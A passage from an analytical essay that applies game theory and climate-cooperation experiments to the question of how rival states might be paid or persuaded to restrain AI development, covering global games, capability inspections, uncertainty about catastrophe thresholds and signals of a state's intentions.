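In theory, even slight uncertainty about the payoffs can determine what both states do. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) analyses games with two players and two choices, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small error. It shows that as the error shrinks towards zero, players who reason through each other's choices must choose the risk-dominant option, which is the better reply to a rival equally likely to choose either.

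In the running example, a government that estimates c at 15 races whatever its rival does. One that estimates c at 17 is in a stag hunt, but it needs to be 94% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower than its own as higher, and a rival with a low enough estimate will race, so it can't be that confident and races too. A government with an estimate of 18 must then allow for a rival at 17 that races, and the same reasoning applies to each higher estimate until the estimate reaches 32, where 50% confidence is enough.

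States that put c between 16 and 32 would therefore race, although both would rather hold back together. An adviser relying on assurance alone should ask whether the other state puts c above 32, not just above 16. Paying each state 6 for holding back would lower that threshold from 32 to 20.

The theory is less reassuring above 32 than it seems. Showing that states must hold back there requires some level of danger at which a state would hold back even if its rival raced, because the argument starts at that level and works downwards. Fudenberg and Koh's model has such a level, but with the RAND payoffs, racing always remains possible.

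The result also becomes less definite with more states or more choices. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended it to any number of players and actions in *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities* (2003), but found that the outcome may depend on fine details of the errors. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites strong experimental support for the general approach. But Dal Bó and colleagues saw two groups of students reach opposite outcomes in the same stag hunt, so a government should treat 32 as a warning rather than a precise boundary.

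### What inspections reveal about who is ahead

Inspectors who check whether a state is holding back may also learn how advanced its AI is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines whether such knowledge makes a race safer. In the model, two states choose how much speed to give up for safety, so restraint means developing more carefully rather than stopping. A disaster caused by the winner harms both states.

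When capabilities are public, the states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. In a simulation from their 2023 manuscript, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. The switch comes at about the level of decisiveness where a lead equal to a tenth of the full range of safety gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

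They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Openness might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival and led President Eisenhower to give new priority to an American satellite programme he had let drift.

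The combined offer could go wrong in the same way. Suppose inspections raised a state's confidence to 90%, but also showed that its rival was closer than it had thought, so that racing would add 30 percentage points to its chance of being first instead of 20. Its racing gain would rise from 16 to 24. With c at 10, it would want 15 to hold back, more than the 13.5 it wanted before the inspections. Inspectors should therefore report whether each side is keeping to the agreed limits and, where they can, leave out how good its models are. This matters most late in a race, when both sides know what has to be done and a small lead is more likely to decide the result.

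Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A state that greatly fears disaster still cuts its own safety when its rival fears disaster less. An adviser who overestimates the rival's fear will therefore probably overestimate how careful both states will be.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Experts disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, and about how far development can go before one becomes likely. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe harms cooperation much more than uncertainty about its severity.

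Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy up to ten chips for the group at 10 cents each, then up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, and then chose how many chips to buy.

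When the students knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed and all 20 groups suffered the loss, whether or not they knew its size beforehand. The loss was certain for 16 of these groups and at least 80% likely for the other four.

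If a group has exactly the 150 chips needed, a student who withholds a €1 chip saves 95 cents and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. Contributing it is then worth 15 cents to the student, or 20 cents with the ordinary return, so a selfish student keeps the euro. The first situation is a coordination game with the same two outcomes as a stag hunt, and the second is a prisoner's dilemma.

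In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied the width of the range, with 100 students in each version. In theory, cooperation holds only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. The second column below follows from the rules of the game.

| Threshold | Return on a €1 chip that might matter | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
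|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered it.

AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each state 200, and a state would gain 16 by building the next generation of models before its rival. If experts agree that one of the next five generations will cause the catastrophe, and each is equally likely to, the next generation carries a 20% risk and c is 40. If it could equally be any of the next twenty, the risk is 5% and c is 10. The catastrophe is as bad and as certain to come eventually in both cases, but the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

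The climate game differs from AI development in several ways. The students knew that a threshold existed and knew the odds exactly, whereas people still dispute whether AI has a comparable threshold. Safety research might also move an AI threshold, while nothing the students did could change theirs. The group in the climate game only had to reach a total, so generous members could make up for selfish ones, whereas one careless AI developer might be enough to cause the disaster. A student who gave nothing saved a few euros but gained no power over the others, so the game had no equivalent of the fear of coming second. The last two differences suggest that restraint in AI could be harder than the experiments imply. On the other hand, two governments can watch each other over years, while the students chose only once.

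Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is very uncertain, fear of the catastrophe will not sustain an agreement, and negotiators need other means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, this supports keeping a payment or a penalty in the offer until experts can locate the danger much more precisely.

### Signs of which game a state is in

A negotiator can learn something about which game the other state is in from whether it would give up money for stricter inspections of both sides. A demand to inspect the rival is not enough, because a state that plans to cheat also wants its rival to hold back. For a state that means to hold back, the rival's restraint is worth 16 + c, so ten more percentage points of confidence in that restraint are worth 5.6 if c is 40 (a stag hunt) but only 2.6 if c is 10 (a prisoner's dilemma). If the negotiator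 offers those ten points in return for cutting the payment by 4, a stag hunter should accept and a state in a prisoner's dilemma should refuse. A demand for money alone is weaker evidence, since a stag hunter may hold out for money it doesn't need.

Kept promises are better evidence of which game is being played than promises alone, which are a poor guide. In the 2012 experiment, students who did not know the threshold proposed a higher group target than those who did (166 chips against 152) but gave about half as much (77 against 151). Based on the shares of students who kept their pledges, an analyst who starts with even odds and sees one kept promise should put the chance of a coordination game at 84% if the alternative is the game with the widest range of thresholds. If the choice is between the two versions on either side of the dividing line, the chance is only 59%, and three kept promises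 would raise it to about 75% if they were independent. Governments may be more calculating than students and keep small promises in order to break a large one.

The payer can also take a step first and see whether the state matches it without being paid. A refusal wouldn't by itself show which game the state is in, because a stag hunter less than 40% confident that its rival will stop would also refuse. The state must therefore be able to check the step itself, for example by having its own inspectors confirm that a training centre is idle. If the state accepts that its rival has stopped but keeps racing, it is probably not in a stag hunt.

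A state's response to an accident at home is another clue to which game it is playing. If it slows down without waiting for its rival, it either fears losses that its own restraint would prevent or has some confidence that the rival will follow. Either reason reduces the compensation it would need. The slowdown should affect the training of new models and last after the news has faded, since a government might halt sales for a month just to calm the public. The slowdown is a stronger sign of a stag hunt if the government also invites its rival to match it.

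Carrying on after an accident is weaker evidence. Trump's refusal to slow AI development two months after the Hugging Face breach is some evidence that he thinks c is low, but a president who feared AI and distrusted China might have done the same.

### If the two governments assess the danger together

A joint assessment could reduce the compensation needed for restraint. If it persuaded a state that c was 40 rather than 10, the state's price would fall from 13.5 to 6 at 25% confidence, and from 7 to zero at 90%. It would also help with the problem Carlsson and van Damme identified. If both governments relied on the same estimate, and each knew that the other did, neither would need to worry that its rival had privately reached a lower one. Mutual restraint would then be possible at any c above 16, if each government was confident enough that the other would show restraint.

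But the two governments could agree about the danger and still not cooperate. Abraham and colleagues note that the governments could also agree that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks.

An assessment may also raise the price. Suppose the state thinks c is equally likely to be 10 or 40. It expects to lose 25 on average, so at 90% confidence it would hold back without payment. If a study then settled the question, the state would want 7 if c was 10 and nothing if c was 40. The study therefore raises the payer's expected bill from zero to 3.5. At 25% confidence, the average price is 9.75 with or without the study.

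This is a poor reason to avoid the study. A state that agreed to hold back because it overestimated the danger could leave as soon as it learned the truth, and its rival might not be ready. The payer could instead agree to pay nothing while the joint estimate of c stayed above about 18, and to pay 7 if it fell to 10. The state would then have a reason to argue for low estimates, so the assessors would need evidence that both sides could check.

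Compensation may instead need to fall if fear of AI grows. Roussel and colleagues think it is growing, and cite expert statements and opinion polls, including a 2023 YouGov survey in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Public concern is only indirect evidence of what a government believes, but if governments did become more worried, a payment fixed for twenty years at today's price would soon be too high.

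A joint assessment would have to be quite precise to change behaviour. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of what was left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

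| What the group knew | Average total given | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

Only the narrower warning clearly raised contributions. The difference in success rates between the second and fourth rows was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each. Even after the narrower warning, only a fifth of the groups gave the $132 that would make them safe. The players also had five rounds left to act on the warning, whereas a government might learn where the danger lies only after its laboratories have reached it.

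After a reassuring assessment, an outsider that gains only from reducing the danger would pay less, while the state would demand more. If the assessors concluded that the next five generations of models were safe, c for the next generation would be zero and the state would want the full 16 to forgo it. The outsider might then sensibly pay nothing now and offer to pay for a slowdown before the sixth generation.
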